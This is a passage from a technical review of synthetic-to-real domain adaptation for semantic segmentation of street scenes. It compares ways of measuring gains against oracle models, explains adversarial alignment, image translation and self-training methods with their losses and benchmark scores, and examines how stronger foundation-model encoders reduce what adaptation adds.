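The share of the gap seems to be the most informative of the three measures because it accounts for both the starting point and the possible improvement. But it is only as reliable as the oracle score, which depends on the network, the image size, the number of labels and the quality of the training.

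The clearest case is DeepLabV2, the network that most adaptation papers used for several years. Three groups trained it on the same full set of 2,975 labelled Cityscapes photographs. Chen and colleagues got 65.3, and Wang and colleagues got 65.9. Hoyer and colleagues got 67.4, then 72.1 after adding learning-rate warmup, a simple technique that starts training with very small updates to the network and gradually increases them.

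A difference of this size between oracles changes how much of the gap a method appears to close. With warmup, Hoyer and colleagues' DeepLabV2 scored 34.3 without adaptation and 54.2 with it, so adaptation closed 53% of the gap to their oracle's 72.1. If they had used Chen and colleagues' oracle score of 65.3, the same adapted model would have closed 64%. A badly trained oracle therefore makes an adaptation method look better. A fair comparison uses an oracle with the same network, image size and training recipe as the adapted model.

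Most oracles in this field score lower because they use reduced images. Adaptation papers usually shrink Cityscapes photographs to half their width and height, because the graphics card has to hold images from two domains and sometimes additional networks. Hoyer and colleagues note that their oracles therefore score lower than the figures in papers on ordinary supervised training. Cordts and colleagues measured this effect on FCN-8s, which fell from 65.3 to 61.9 with half-size images. True labels at half resolution still score 97.2 when enlarged, so coarser output explains very little of the drop, and the loss must come mainly from detail the network can no longer detect in the smaller images.

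The number of labels also matters, and the standard 2,975 is arbitrary. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, DeepLabV2 scored 58.6 with 1,000 labelled photographs and 65.3 with all 2,975. The score was still rising, so more labels would probably have raised it further.

Other kinds of data can also lift a model above its oracle. When Wang and colleagues trained on GTA frames together with all the Cityscapes labels, their method scored 69.1, against 65.9 for the labels alone. Chen and colleagues got 69.8 against 65.3. Hoffman and colleagues used unlabelled photographs to adapt the 2016 network from the training cities to the validation cities, which raised its score from 64.0 to 67.8. The oracle is therefore only a rough limit, or what Sankaranarayanan and colleagues call a "crude upper bound".

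Extra synthetic data does not always help, though. Wang and colleagues also tried a simpler adaptation method with GTA and all the Cityscapes labels, and it scored 59.7, 6.2 points below the oracle. They think the model overfitted to the game frames.

### How many labelled photographs was adaptation worth?

Another way to judge a gain is to estimate how many labelled target photographs would have produced the same score. The best evidence comes from 2020 and 2021 papers on semi-supervised domain adaptation, where training uses labels for a few target photographs as well as for the source images.

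Chen and colleagues give the fullest comparison, using DeepLabV2 throughout. The middle column shows the better of two semi-supervised methods, which also train on the remaining Cityscapes photographs without their labels. The last column shows the team's own method, with the GTA frames added to the training data.

| Labelled Cityscapes photographs | Labels only | With unlabelled photographs | With unlabelled photographs and GTA |
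|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 41.9 | 50.8 | 61.2 |
| 200 | 47.7 | 54.8 | 60.5 |
| 500 | 55.5 | 61.7 | 64.3 |
| 1,000 | 58.6 | 64.8 | 66.6 |
| 2,975 | 65.3 | – | 69.8 |

The best unsupervised adaptation method in their comparison scored 50.6 when adapting from GTA without Cityscapes labels. Training only on labelled photographs took between 200 and 500 of them to reach that score. But adaptation also uses the unlabelled photographs, so the fairer comparison is with the middle column, where 100 labelled photographs were enough to match it. Labelling 100 photographs at an hour and a half each takes about 150 hours, which is real work, but not much for a company that wants to put a car on the road.

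SYNTHIA did worse on this test. The best adaptation method that Chen and colleagues list for it scored 51.8 over 13 classes. Wang and colleagues report a score of 52.6 from training on 50 labelled photographs, with no synthetic images or unlabelled photographs.

The synthetic images were still useful. With 100 labels, the method that used GTA scored 10.4 points higher than the best one without it, and with 1,000 labels it was still 1.8 points ahead. Some of that lead may come from the method rather than the GTA images, but the pattern fits the dataset makers' own tests from 2016.

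The first few labels help the most. Wang and colleagues raised an adapted model's score from 42.4 to about 50 by adding 50 labelled photographs, above the 48.5 they give as the best unsupervised result of the time. Part of the reason may be that a model cannot learn labelling conventions from unlabelled photographs.

These label counts are approximate. In the last column of the table, the score falls from 61.2 to 60.5 as the number of labels doubles, so differences of a point or so probably mean little. A photograph can also be partly labelled, so the number of photographs doesn't determine the amount of work. Liu, Ferstl and colleagues (2021), in *Domain Adaptation for Semantic Segmentation via Patch-Wise Contrastive Learning*, labelled a random quarter of the small blocks in each of 200 photographs and scored 55.9. Fifty fully labelled photographs, with about the same labelled area, gave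 54.2. Spreading the labels over more streets was better, at least if an annotator can label scattered blocks as quickly as the same area in whole images.

These label counts also depend on the methods of their time. By the end of 2021, Hoyer and colleagues had raised the adapted score of DeepLabV2 to 56.0, slightly above what Chen and colleagues got from 500 labels alone. The new training recipe would have helped the supervised models too, so it is unclear how many labels adaptation is worth. Adaptation can also be combined with labels. In 2025, Englert and colleagues used both and needed only a sixteenth of the Cityscapes labels to match a fully supervised model.

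### Points, per cent or share of the gap

The table below gives all three measures for five GTA to Cityscapes results. The 2016 row is from Hoffman and colleagues, the 2017 row from Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, the two 2021 rows from Hoyer and colleagues, and the 2025 row from Englert and colleagues.

| Network | Source-only | Adapted | Oracle | Gain in points | Relative gain | Share of the gap |
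|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dilated FCN, 2016 | 21.1 | 27.1 | 64.0 | 6.0 | 28% | 14% |
| FCN-8s, 2017 | 29.6 | 37.1 | 57.6 | 7.5 | 25% | 27% |
| DeepLabV2, 2021 | 34.3 | 54.2 | 72.1 | 19.9 | 58% | 53% |
| SegFormer, 2021 | 45.6 | 58.2 | 76.4 | 12.6 | 28% | 41% |
| DINOv2-based, 2025 | 71.8 | 79.8 | 85.0 | 8.0 | 11% | 61% |

The 2025 result has the smallest relative gain of the five but closed the largest share of its gap. The 2016 method and the 2021 SegFormer both have a relative gain of 28%, although SegFormer gained twice as many points and closed three times as much of its gap. The 2025 model also scores higher before adaptation than the 2016 and 2017 oracles.

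Points are the safest default for reporting a gain, because they need no oracle and are easy to check by subtraction. They mislead when the baselines are far apart, because a weak baseline leaves more to gain. Hoyer and colleagues used the same adaptation method for both 2021 rows, and it added 7.3 points more to DeepLabV2 than to SegFormer. SegFormer still finished 4.0 points higher, so it was the better choice of network.

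Relative gain is the least trustworthy measure. It divides the gain by the source-only score, so a weaker baseline makes the same gain look larger. The curriculum method gained 6.6 points from a baseline of 22.3, or 30%. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues' method gained 7.5 points from 29.6, or 25%. The second method gained more points and reached a much higher score, but its relative gain is smaller.

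Relative gains also depend on the choice of zero point. They are calculated from an mIoU of 0, but a prediction that ignores the image completely scores about 10. If we subtract that 10 from the 2016 baseline, the same 6.0 points are a gain of about 55% instead of 28%. Neither figure is more correct, which is a good reason not to rely on either.

The share of the gap closed is the best measure of how much of the damage from domain shift a method repaired. But it depends on the oracle, and it becomes more sensitive to small changes in mIoU as the gap shrinks. One point of mIoU was 2.3% of the gap in 2016 and 7.6% in 2025. If the gap were only 2 points, a 1-point gain that might be luck would close half of it. The share can also exceed 100%, because the oracle's score is not a true upper limit.

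Hoyer and colleagues use another measure, relative performance, which is the adapted score divided by the oracle score. It is 75% for DeepLabV2 and 76% for SegFormer. This suits their purpose of choosing a network, but it doesn't measure what adaptation contributed. The 2025 model would score 94% on it, but would have scored 84% without any adaptation.

Readers can calculate any of these figures if a paper reports the source-only, adapted and oracle scores of one network, trained and tested in the same way.

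## What do adaptation methods do to raise the score?

Most adaptation methods belong to one of three families. Adversarial alignment trains the segmentation network until a second network can no longer distinguish its features or predictions on synthetic images from those on photographs. Image translation changes the synthetic images to look like photographs. Self-training uses the network's own predictions on the photographs as training labels. Adversarial methods led these benchmarks in the early years, and most of the leading methods since 2021 build on self-training.

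### The theory behind alignment

As Wei, Ma and colleagues note in *Rein++* (2025), many adaptation methods take their inspiration from a theoretical analysis by Shai Ben-David and co-authors. Its main result limits how badly a model can do on the target. For a model h that chooses between two classes, and that comes from a family H of possible models, the bound is

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ*

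- ε_T(h) and ε_S(h) are the model's error rates on the target and on the source.
- d(S, T) is the divergence between the two domains. Any two models in H disagree on some share of the source images and on some share of the target images. The divergence is twice the largest difference between those shares that any pair in H produces.
- λ* is the smallest value of ε_S(h′) + ε_T(h′) for any model h′ in H, which is the combined error of the best single model for both domains.

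Ordinary training on source labels reduces ε_S. The divergence depends only on the images, so unlabelled photographs are enough to estimate it. Researchers usually do this by training a classifier to tell source images from target images. If even a good classifier fails on the network's features, the divergence in those features is probably small. Alignment methods try to make the network produce features on which the classifier fails.

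Nobody can measure λ* without target labels, and it may be large. Where the two datasets label the same kind of vehicle differently, as with trams, no single model can match both. The fence class in SYNTHIA may be another example. Its IoU on Cityscapes was 0.0 in 2016, and Cheon and colleagues had raised it only to 10.3 by 2026. The same method reaches 60.4 for fences when trained on GTA. Both scores come from the same Cityscapes photographs, so the obstacle is probably what SYNTHIA shows or labels as a fence.

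Alignment can also cause errors when class proportions differ between the domains. Suppose people cover 2% of the pixels in the source and 1% in the target. A network that labels the source perfectly and predicts the same class proportions in both domains must mislabel at least 1% of the target pixels.

The bound covers only one target, because both d(S, T) and λ* depend on T. A method that reduces the divergence between GTA and Cityscapes may leave the divergence between GTA and photographs from Tokyo unchanged, or increase it. A guarantee for Tokyo would require recalculating both terms for Tokyo.

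The bound is also often too loose to predict a score, and it applies to error rates in two-class problems, while the benchmarks use mIoU over up to 19 classes. The bound is a reason to try alignment, but experiments are needed to tell whether alignment works.

### Adversarial alignment of features and outputs

In 2016, Hoffman and colleagues aligned source and target features by adding a second network, the discriminator. It classifies each region of the image as source or target, using the last layer of features before the prediction. Training alternates between improving the discriminator and changing the segmentation network's features to make it less accurate. This step raised the score from 21.1 to 25.5.

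Tsai, Hung and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Adapt Structured Output Space for Semantic Segmentation*, gave the discriminator the predictions instead. Features encode appearance, shape and context in a great many numbers, while a prediction has just one probability per class at each pixel. Street scenes from two domains can also look very different and still have similar label maps, with road at the bottom and sky at the top. The segmentation network minimises

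L = L_seg(x_S) + λ_adv L_adv(x_T)

L_adv(x_T) = −Σ_j log D_j(g(x_T))

x_S is a source image, x_T is a target image, and L_seg is the cross-entropy loss, which penalises low probabilities for the correct source labels. The segmentation network g outputs class probabilities, and D_j is the discriminator's estimate, at position j, of the probability that g's output came from a source image. λ_adv weights the adversarial loss L_adv, which is small when the discriminator assigns a high source probability to the output for a target image. The discriminator is trained at the same time to distinguish source outputs from target outputs, and is not needed after training.

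This loss can correct any errors from the gap that make the label maps look unusual, such as patches of "building" in the middle of a road, but it does not identify which pixels are wrong.

In experiments by Tsai and colleagues, a source-only model with a ResNet-101 encoder scored 36.6. Aligning features raised the score to 39.3, while aligning outputs instead raised it to 41.4. Adding a second discriminator, on predictions from an earlier layer, raised it further to 42.4. Of the 4.8 points gained by aligning outputs with one discriminator, 1.4 came from cars, whose IoU rose from 49.9 to 76.3. IoU fell from 36.0 to 32.5 for bicycles and from 25.5 to 23.6 for poles. They note that small objects easily merge into the background.

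Feature alignment was also much more sensitive to the weight λ_adv:

| λ_adv | 0.0005 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligning features | 35.3 | 39.3 | 35.9 | 32.8 |
| Aligning outputs | 40.2 | 41.4 | 40.4 | 40.1 |

Feature alignment scored worse than no adaptation at three of the four weights. Output alignment's scores varied less across the weights, which may matter more in practice than its 2.1-point lead at the best weight, because someone with no target labels would have no direct way of knowing which weight to choose. Changing the discriminator's loss to a least-squares version also had a large effect, raising the output-aligned score from 41.4 to 44.1.

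A later method, ADVENT, aligns the uncertainty of the network's predictions on source and target images. *Semantic Image Segmentation* (2023) explains that ADVENT replaces each class probability p with −p log p before the adversarial step. This quantity is zero when p is 0 or 1 and positive in between. Predictions tend to be more certain on source images than on target images, so the alignment pushes the network towards more certain predictions on photographs. ADVENT scored 45.5, which *Structured prototype regularization for synthetic-to-real driving scene parsing* (2026) lists as 8.4 points above a source-only model.

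### Repainting the source images

Image translation uses a discriminator on the pictures themselves. A generator G repaints a game frame, and another network, F, turns the result back into a game frame. In one common design, called CycleGAN, the loss for this direction is essentially

L_G = −log D(G(x_S)) + λ_cyc ‖F(G(x_S)) − x_S‖₁

D(·) is the discriminator's probability that a picture is a real photograph, ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute differences between pixel values, and λ_cyc is a weight. The first term rewards G for producing pictures that the discriminator rates as real. The second penalises repainting that F cannot undo, which makes G less likely to replace the scene with a different one. A segmentation network then trains on the repainted frame with the original labels.

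Translation works on appearance alone, and leaves the layout, class frequencies and labelling conventions of the source as they were.

CyCADA (Hoffman and colleagues, 2017) has separate versions for feature alignment and image translation, so the two can be compared. Tsai and colleagues list the feature alignment version at 29.2 mean IoU and the image translation version at 34.8, both with a VGG-16 encoder. Buses, traffic signs, terrain and traffic lights account for 3.3 points of the 5.6-point difference. IoU for signs was 5.8 with feature alignment and 21.9 with image translation, while IoU for road was slightly lower with translation.

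Tsai and colleagues scored 35.0 using output alignment with the same encoder, almost the same as repainting. They suggest combining the two methods, since repainting changes the training images and alignment changes the loss. Many later methods combined them, often with self-training. Translation has also continued with newer image generators. Englert and Dubbelman's *VFM-UDA++* (2025) lists a 2023 method that translates images with a diffusion model and scores 75.3.

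### Self-training, step by step

Many early versions of self-training labelled all the photographs, trained on them, and repeated both steps. ProDA, the best earlier method in Hoyer and colleagues' comparison, needed several stages of training and several days on four data-centre graphics cards. Their method, DAFormer, updates the pseudo-labels as it trains and takes 16 hours on one consumer card.

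The main danger is confirmation bias. If the network labels a bicycle as a motorcycle and then trains on that label, it becomes more likely to repeat the mistake. Most parts of the modern loop are meant to limit this problem. The loop uses two copies of the network, called the student and the teacher.

1. The student trains on a labelled game frame in the usual way.

2. The teacher labels a photograph. Its weights φ are a running average of the student's weights θ, updated after every step as φ ← αφ + (1 − α)θ. With α = 0.99, the teacher moves 1% of the way towards the student each time, so it mostly reflects the last few hundred steps. One bad update to the student hardly changes the pseudo-labels.

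3. The method calculates a confidence weight q, the share of pixels where the teacher's highest class probability is above a threshold τ of 0.968. If 70% of the pixels pass, the photograph's pseudo-labels get a weight of 0.7. Photographs therefore count for less when the teacher is unsure, as it often is early in training.

4. The method mixes the two images. This step comes from DACS, which Tranheden, Olsson and colleagues published in 2021. It cuts out the pixels of about half the classes in the game frame and pastes them onto the photograph, together with their labels. The student trains on this mixture, after random changes to its colours and sharpness, while the teacher sees the clean photograph. The student thus has to reproduce the teacher's labels under harder conditions, in pictures that contain both domains.

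5. A feature-distance loss keeps the student close to its pretrained state. The encoder starts with features learned from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and training on game frames can damage them. Hoyer and colleagues saw the score for trains drop early in training. They therefore penalise the distance between the student's features and those of the original encoder. They do this only for "thing" classes, such as cars and people, because ImageNet mostly labels objects rather than surfaces such as road or sky.

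6. The student labels a photograph with parts hidden. *MIC* (2022), short for masked image consistency, introduced this step. The teacher sees the whole photograph, and the student has to give the same labels from what remains. Englert and Dubbelman, who adopt the technique, hide 70% of the image. A student that can see only part of a bus has to use the surroundings to label the rest.

The combined loss is

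L = L_S + L_mix + λ_FD L_FD + λ_M L_mask

with

L_S = −Σ_j Σ_c y_S(j, c) log g_θ(x_S)(j, c)

L_mix = −Σ_j w(j) Σ_c y_mix(j, c) log g_θ(x_mix)(j, c)

L_FD = (1/K) Σ_k ‖F₀(x_S)(k) − F_θ(x_S)(k)‖₂

L_mask = −q Σ_j Σ_c p_T(j, c) log g_θ(M ⊙ x_T)(j, c)

The symbols are:

- x_S is a source image and y_S its labels, where y_S(j, c) is 1 if pixel j belongs to class c and 0 otherwise.
- x_T is a target photograph and p_T the teacher's pseudo-labels for it, in the same format.
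- g_θ(x)(j, c) is the probability that the student, with weights θ, gives class c at pixel j of image x.
- x_mix is the mixed image. Its labels y_mix come from y_S on the pasted pixels and from p_T on the others.
- w(j) is 1 on the pasted pixels and q, the confidence weight from step 3, on the others.
- F₀ and F_θ are the features of the original encoder and of the student's encoder. The index k runs over the K positions in the feature map where a thing class dominates, and ‖·‖₂ is the ordinary straight-line distance.
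- M is a random mask of zeros and ones, and M ⊙ x_T is the photograph with the masked parts set to zero.
- λ_FD and λ_M are weights. Hoyer and colleagues set λ_FD to 0.005.

DAFormer uses the first three terms, and MIC adds the fourth. Wei and colleagues use the source, mixing and masking terms but freeze the encoder, so they don't need L_FD.

Self-training uses the photographs directly, so it can help with unfamiliar appearance, layout and class frequencies. It has more trouble with labelling conventions, because the pseudo-labels follow the conventions of the source dataset. For example, Cityscapes labels a whole bicycle wheel as "bicycle", but GTA labels only the tyre and spokes. DAFormer sometimes does not label the inside of the wheel as bicycle, which Hoyer and colleagues attribute to GTA's rule.

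### What each part of the loop contributes

Hoyer and colleagues tested the parts of DAFormer on GTA to Cityscapes. The first seven rows use the SegFormer network, and the scores are averages over three runs.

| Training | mIoU |
|---|---|
| Source-only | 45.6 |
| Self-training with mixing, no learning-rate warmup | 51.8 |
| The same, with warmup | 58.2 |
| Warmup and feature distance | 61.7 |
| Warmup and rare class sampling | 64.0 |
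| Warmup, feature distance and rare class sampling | 66.2 |
| The same, with a slower teacher and some pseudo-labels ignored | 67.0 |
| The same, with the DAFormer decoder | 68.3 |

Self-training raises the score more than any other single component. Without it, rare class sampling and feature distance raise the source-only score to only 50.7, and adding it raises the score by another 15.5 points. Warmup, a general training technique with no particular connection to domain shift, also adds 6.4 points.

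Rare class sampling adds 5.8 points. Hoyer and colleagues noticed that the student started to recognise bicycles at different times in different runs, depending on the random order of the images. The later it started, the worse its final score for bicycles. Their solution is to pick a class first and then a random frame that contains it. The probability of picking class c is

P(c) = exp((1 − f_c)/T) / Σ_c′ exp((1 − f_c′)/T)

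where f_c is the share of source pixels that belong to class c, the sum runs over all classes c′, and T controls how strongly the method favours rare classes. With their setting of T = 0.01, a class that covers 0.1% of the pixels is about 2.5 times as likely to be picked as one that covers 1%. A class that covers 30% is almost never picked, but the network still sees plenty of road because nearly every frame contains it.

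The feature-distance loss adds 3.5 points on its own, but only 0.6 when it applies to all classes rather than just the "thing" classes. This loss and rare class sampling both helped with trains, the class where DAFormer improved most over ProDA. ImageNet contains real photographs of trains and buses, so the pretrained encoder may already distinguish vehicles that training on GTA does not separate. If so, the information comes from ImageNet's human labels rather than those of Cityscapes.

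### From DAFormer to foundation models

The next large gain came from higher-resolution images. Hoyer, Dai and Van Gool (2023) write in *Domain Adaptive and Generalizable Network Architectures and Training Strategies* that shrinking the photographs to save memory loses fine detail, while cropping them removes the wider context. *HRDA* (2022) combines small crops at high resolution with large crops at low resolution. It raised DAFormer's score from 68.3 to 73.8, with gains of 9.9 points for traffic signs and 7.5 for poles. Higher resolution also helps supervised networks, so some of the 5.5-point gain may not come from better adaptation.

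Adding masked images to HRDA gives MIC, which raised the score to 75.9 from GTA and from 65.8 to 67.3 from SYNTHIA.

VFM-UDA++ keeps pseudo-labels, mixing, masking and rare class sampling, but replaces the ImageNet encoder with DINOv2. This changed the effect of the feature-distance loss. DAFormer's version lowered the score from 78.1 to 74.0. Englert and Dubbelman replaced it with

L_FD = λ_cos (1 − cos(f₀, f)) + λ₁ ‖f₀ − f‖₁

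where f₀ and f are the features of the original encoder and the student, cos is the cosine of the angle between them, and λ_cos and λ₁ are weights. DINOv2 learned without labels, so it has no particular bias towards objects. The new loss therefore covers the whole image, and because it needs no labels, it also works on photographs. It raised the score to 79.1. An ingredient that helped with one encoder did harm with another, and only a new test could have revealed it.

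Wei and colleagues preserve the pretrained features by freezing the encoder and training small modules between its layers, which have about 1% as many parameters as the encoder. Their method scores 76.9 with the large DINOv2 encoder and 78.2 with Radio-Giant, an encoder trained to imitate several foundation models.

Cheon and colleagues keep the older MiT-B5 encoder and use foundation models only during training. The Segment Anything Model (SAM) draws outlines around objects without naming them. If all the confident pseudo-labels inside an outline are the same class, the whole outline gets that class. They also use DINOv3 to calculate an average feature for each class from labelled source images, and an extra loss pulls the student's features towards their class average. In their own rerun, MIC scored 75.2, which rose to 76.2 with the class averages and to 77.4 with SAM as well. The outlines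 also fill in more of the bicycle wheels, which happens to match the Cityscapes labelling rule.

### Landmark scores

The table lists published scores for methods from each stage. SYNTHIA scores cover 16 classes, except for the 2018 result, which covers 13.

| Year | Method | Encoder | GTA to Cityscapes | SYNTHIA to Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | FCNs in the Wild | VGG-16 | 27.1 | 20.2 |
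| 2018 | Output alignment, two levels | ResNet-101 | 42.4 | 46.7 (13 classes) |
| 2019 | ADVENT | ResNet-101 | 45.5 | 41.2 |
| 2021 | DACS | ResNet-101 | 52.1 | 48.3 |
| 2021 | ProDA | ResNet-101 | 57.5 | 55.5 |
| 2021 | DAFormer | MiT-B5 | 68.3 | 60.9 |
| 2022 | HRDA | MiT-B5 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| 2022 | MIC | MiT-B5 | 75.9 | 67.3 |
| 2025 | Rein++ | Radio-Giant | 78.2 | – |
| 2025 | VFM-UDA++ | DINOv2-B | 79.1 | 69.7 |
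| 2025 | VFM-UDA++ | DINOv2-L | 79.8 | – |
| 2026 | Dual-foundation models | MiT-B5 | 77.4 | 68.8 |

The 2026 method scores lower than VFM-UDA++ on both benchmarks, but it scores the highest of the methods in the table that use the MiT-B5 encoder. Englert and Dubbelman's smallest model scores 76.6 on GTA, higher than MIC's 75.9, with 27 million parameters to MIC's 86 million.

Changes of encoder make it hard to credit the methods themselves with all of this progress. Cheon and colleagues reran several methods on two networks, the older DeepLabV2 with ResNet-101 and the DAFormer network with MiT-B5:

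| Method | DeepLabV2 | DAFormer network |
|---|---|---|
| DAFormer's training method | 57.6 | 66.7 |
| HRDA | 62.7 | 73.7 |
| MIC | 63.5 | 75.2 |

Moving from DAFormer's training method to MIC adds 6.0 points on the older network and 8.5 on the newer one. Switching from the older network to the newer one adds 9.2 to 11.7 points, depending on the method. The newer network would also score higher without adaptation.

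### Which ingredients could overfit this pair of datasets?

A method can overfit a benchmark even if it never trains on the test labels, because researchers tend to keep the ideas that raise the score. The clearest example is a small detail in DAFormer. Hoyer and colleagues noticed bad pseudo-labels at the edges of the photographs, caused by image correction and by the recording car, so they ignored the top 15 and bottom 120 of the 512 rows, more than a quarter of the total. This is sensible for Cityscapes, but the row counts are specific to one camera on one car and would need to change for other datasets.

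The 2016 method's limits on class size rely on a stronger assumption about the scene. They push the predicted area of each class to fall between the average and a high value for that class in the source images, with some exceptions below this range but none above. The limits added 1.6 points when adapting from GTA, 0.4 from SYNTHIA, where the viewpoint varies more, and 0.2 from the training cities of Cityscapes to its validation cities.

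Output alignment also relies on similar layouts, but its gains do not clearly rise or fall with the similarity between datasets. With one discriminator, Tsai and colleagues gained 7.3 points from SYNTHIA over 13 classes. The gain from GTA over the same classes was 5.4 points, even though its viewpoints are closer to those of Cityscapes. The gain from Synscapes, which was designed to resemble Cityscapes, was 7.4 points over 19 classes. All three sources show streets with the road below and the sky above, so these results are weak evidence of how the method would perform with a different layout.

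Mixing may also benefit from the similar camera viewpoints. A car cut from a game frame keeps its position when pasted into a real image, and because both cameras look along a road, it often lands somewhere plausible. If the viewpoints were very different, more cars would land in implausible places, such as the sky. The student might still train successfully, since DACS also worked from SYNTHIA, but it would learn less about where cars normally appear.

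Rare class sampling shows little sign of being tuned on Cityscapes labels. It uses class frequencies from the source alone, and Hoyer and colleagues chose T by counting source pixels. The score also stayed the same when they made T five times larger or smaller. However, the technique closely fits the metric. The largest gains were for riders, trains, motorcycles and bicycles, which are small classes that each count as much as road in the mIoU.

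Some settings have lasted for years. DAFormer took its confidence threshold of 0.968 from DACS, and VFM-UDA++ and Cheon and colleagues still use it. It may be a good value in general, but the many high scores on these two benchmarks are poor evidence for that, because researchers selected it partly on the basis of such scores.

To test a broader target, Englert and Dubbelman trained MIC on three synthetic datasets and on unlabelled photographs from five real ones, including Cityscapes. Its Cityscapes score fell from 75.9 to 73.7, despite the extra data. Under the same change, the score of VFM-UDA++ with DINOv2-B rose from 79.1 to 80.6. Both methods use mixing, masking and rare class sampling, so these alone cannot explain the difference. The encoder is a more likely reason, although the decoder and the feature-distance loss also differ.

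## How much does adaptation add once the source-trained baseline is strong?

In 2025, a network trained only on GTA frames scored 71.8 on Cityscapes, 3.5 points more than DAFormer reached in 2021 by also using Cityscapes photographs. Englert and colleagues then adapted the 2025 network to those photographs, which added 8.0 points. When they started from a better set of synthetic images, adaptation added only 1.8 points.

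### How the source-only score rose from 21.1 to 71.8

The table lists networks trained on GTA without any Cityscapes photographs. The 2016 score comes from Hoffman and colleagues, the 2018 score from Tsai and colleagues, and the 2021 scores from Hoyer and colleagues. Hoyer and colleagues also used their DAFormer and HRDA networks for domain generalisation in 2023, and Wei and colleagues list the results. Rein is an earlier version of Wei and colleagues' method. Englert and Dubbelman give its score and the final score of 71.8.

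| Year | Network | Encoder | Source-only mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Dilated FCN | VGG-16 | 21.1 |
| 2018 | DeepLabV2 | ResNet-101 | 36.6 |
| 2021 | DeepLabV2 | ResNet-101 | 34.3 |
| 2021 | SegFormer | MiT-B5 | 45.6 |
| 2023 | DAFormer | MiT-B5 | 52.3 |
| 2023 | HRDA | MiT-B5 | 57.4 |
| 2024 | Rein | DINOv2-L | 66.4 |
| 2025 | VFM-UDA++ | DINOv2-L | 71.8 |

If the gains are counted in steps that pass through the 2021 ResNet-101 score, the steps that introduced a new encoder account for 33.5 of the 50.7 points. The other 17.2 came from better decoders, higher resolution and better training with the same encoder. This split is rough because the steps with a new encoder usually changed other things too.

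Hoyer and colleagues tested three networks with convolutional encoders that were newer than DeepLabV2, including DeepLabV3+. Without adaptation, all three scored between 30.9 and 32.3, below DeepLabV2. SegFormer, whose MiT-B5 encoder is a transformer, scored much higher. A transformer uses the content of each image to compute how much each part should influence the others, whereas a convolutional network applies the same learned filters to every image.

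To test whether SegFormer's encoder or decoder mattered more, the team replaced each in turn and adapted the resulting networks to Cityscapes. Replacing the encoder with ResNet-101 lowered the adapted score from 58.2 to 50.9, while replacing the decoder lowered it only to 56.8. As an explanation, they suggest that transformers rely more on shape and convolutional networks more on texture. That would fit the earlier finding that synthetic and real street scenes differ more in texture than in shape, but they did not test it.

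### What adaptation adds to the same network

The best way to separate progress in adaptation from progress in the source-trained baseline is to compare each network with its own adapted version. Between 2016 and 2025, the adapted score rose by 52.7 points, from 27.1 to 79.8, while the source-only score rose by 50.7. Adaptation added 6.0 points in 2016 and 8.0 in 2025, so its growth accounts for only 2.0 of the 52.7 points.

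Adaptation methods did improve. By 2021, adaptation was adding 19.9 points to DeepLabV2, and this larger gain accounted for about half of the rise in adapted scores since 2016. By 2025, the baseline had risen another 37.5 points, while the gain from adaptation had shrunk by 11.9 points. The 2025 baseline no longer made many of the errors that adaptation had corrected in 2021.

The same pattern appears when one team tries several encoders. The table's first three rows are from Hoyer and colleagues, who used basic self-training with mixed images. The next five are from Wei and colleagues, and the last is from Englert and colleagues. CLIP is an encoder trained on pairs of images and captions, and InternVL is the image encoder of a large vision-language model.

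| Encoder | Source-only | Adapted | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 29.3 | 52.1 | 22.8 |
| ResNet-101 | 36.9 | 53.3 | 16.4 |
| MiT-B5 | 46.2 | 58.8 | 12.6 |
| CLIP-L | 62.4 | 72.0 | 9.6 |
| EVA02-L | 67.8 | 76.7 | 8.9 |
| DINOv2-L | 70.7 | 76.9 | 6.2 |
| InternVL-6B | 71.0 | 77.0 | 6.0 |
| Radio-Giant | 71.9 | 78.2 | 6.3 |
| DINOv2-L, VFM-UDA++ | 71.8 | 79.8 | 8.0 |

Adaptation tends to narrow the differences between encoders. ResNet-101 is 7.6 points ahead of ResNet-50 before adaptation and 1.2 points ahead after it. Radio-Giant's lead over CLIP-L falls from 9.5 points to 6.2.

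The baseline doesn't determine the gain, though. Adaptation raises HRDA from 57.4 to 73.8. That 16.4-point gain is larger than the one MiT-B5 got from basic self-training, even though MiT-B5 started 11.2 points lower. A better method can still extract more from the photographs. The gains of Wei and colleagues may also come partly from the Segment Anything Model, which helps train their adapted networks but not their source-only ones.

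Gains from add-ons to existing adaptation methods also shrink as the methods get stronger, but less sharply. When Cheon and colleagues added their two foundation models to methods running on DeepLabV2, the oldest method gained 2.8 points and the strongest gained 1.8.

### A good encoder can lose its advantage in training

Source-only scores with foundation models depend heavily on how the models are trained. Wei and colleagues compared three ways of training on GTA frames. The first updates all the weights. The second freezes the encoder and trains only the part that turns its features into labels. The third, their own method Rein-G, trains small modules between the layers of a frozen encoder. Each module compares the features of each image patch with a set of learned vectors, and the best matches determine a small correction to the features.

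| Encoder | All weights trained | Encoder frozen | Rein-G |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-L | 56.3 | 54.8 | 62.4 |
| EVA02-L | 66.3 | 62.2 | 67.8 |
| Radio-Giant | 69.3 | 66.3 | 71.9 |
| DINOv2-L | 65.7 | 68.1 | 70.7 |
| DINOv2-Giant | 64.6 | 69.0 | 71.9 |

With both DINOv2 encoders, training all the weights on game frames lowered the score on real photographs, and the drop was bigger for the larger encoder. Wei and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. As they trained more weights, the network fitted GTA better, but its score on real photographs peaked at the small number that Rein-G trains.

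Training only a small number of weights does not always beat leaving the encoder frozen. With DINOv2-L, four other methods of this kind scored between 66.7 and 69.0, and two of them did worse than the frozen encoder.

Englert and colleagues got 71.8 from DINOv2-L while training the whole encoder, 6.1 points more than Wei and colleagues did. They used a different decoder and an add-on that supplies features at several resolutions. They also gave the encoder a tenth of the decoder's learning rate, with even smaller updates for its earlier layers. These smaller updates may protect the pretrained features much as freezing does.

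So "DINOv2 trained on GTA" does not identify a single baseline. Englert and Dubbelman report a GTA-only score of 71.8 in their main comparison, but elsewhere in the paper they give 59.2, with 77.1 after adaptation. They do not name the model behind those last two figures. The 77.1 matches the score of an earlier method with a smaller DINOv2 encoder, so the two figures may come from a weaker network. If both come from one network, adaptation added 17.9 points, more than twice the gain in the main comparison.

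Test settings can change a baseline's score. Wei and colleagues list the original Rein at 67.5, while Englert and Dubbelman's table lists it at 66.4. Wei and colleagues note that some of their scores are slightly higher than in their earlier paper because they tested on full-size photographs.

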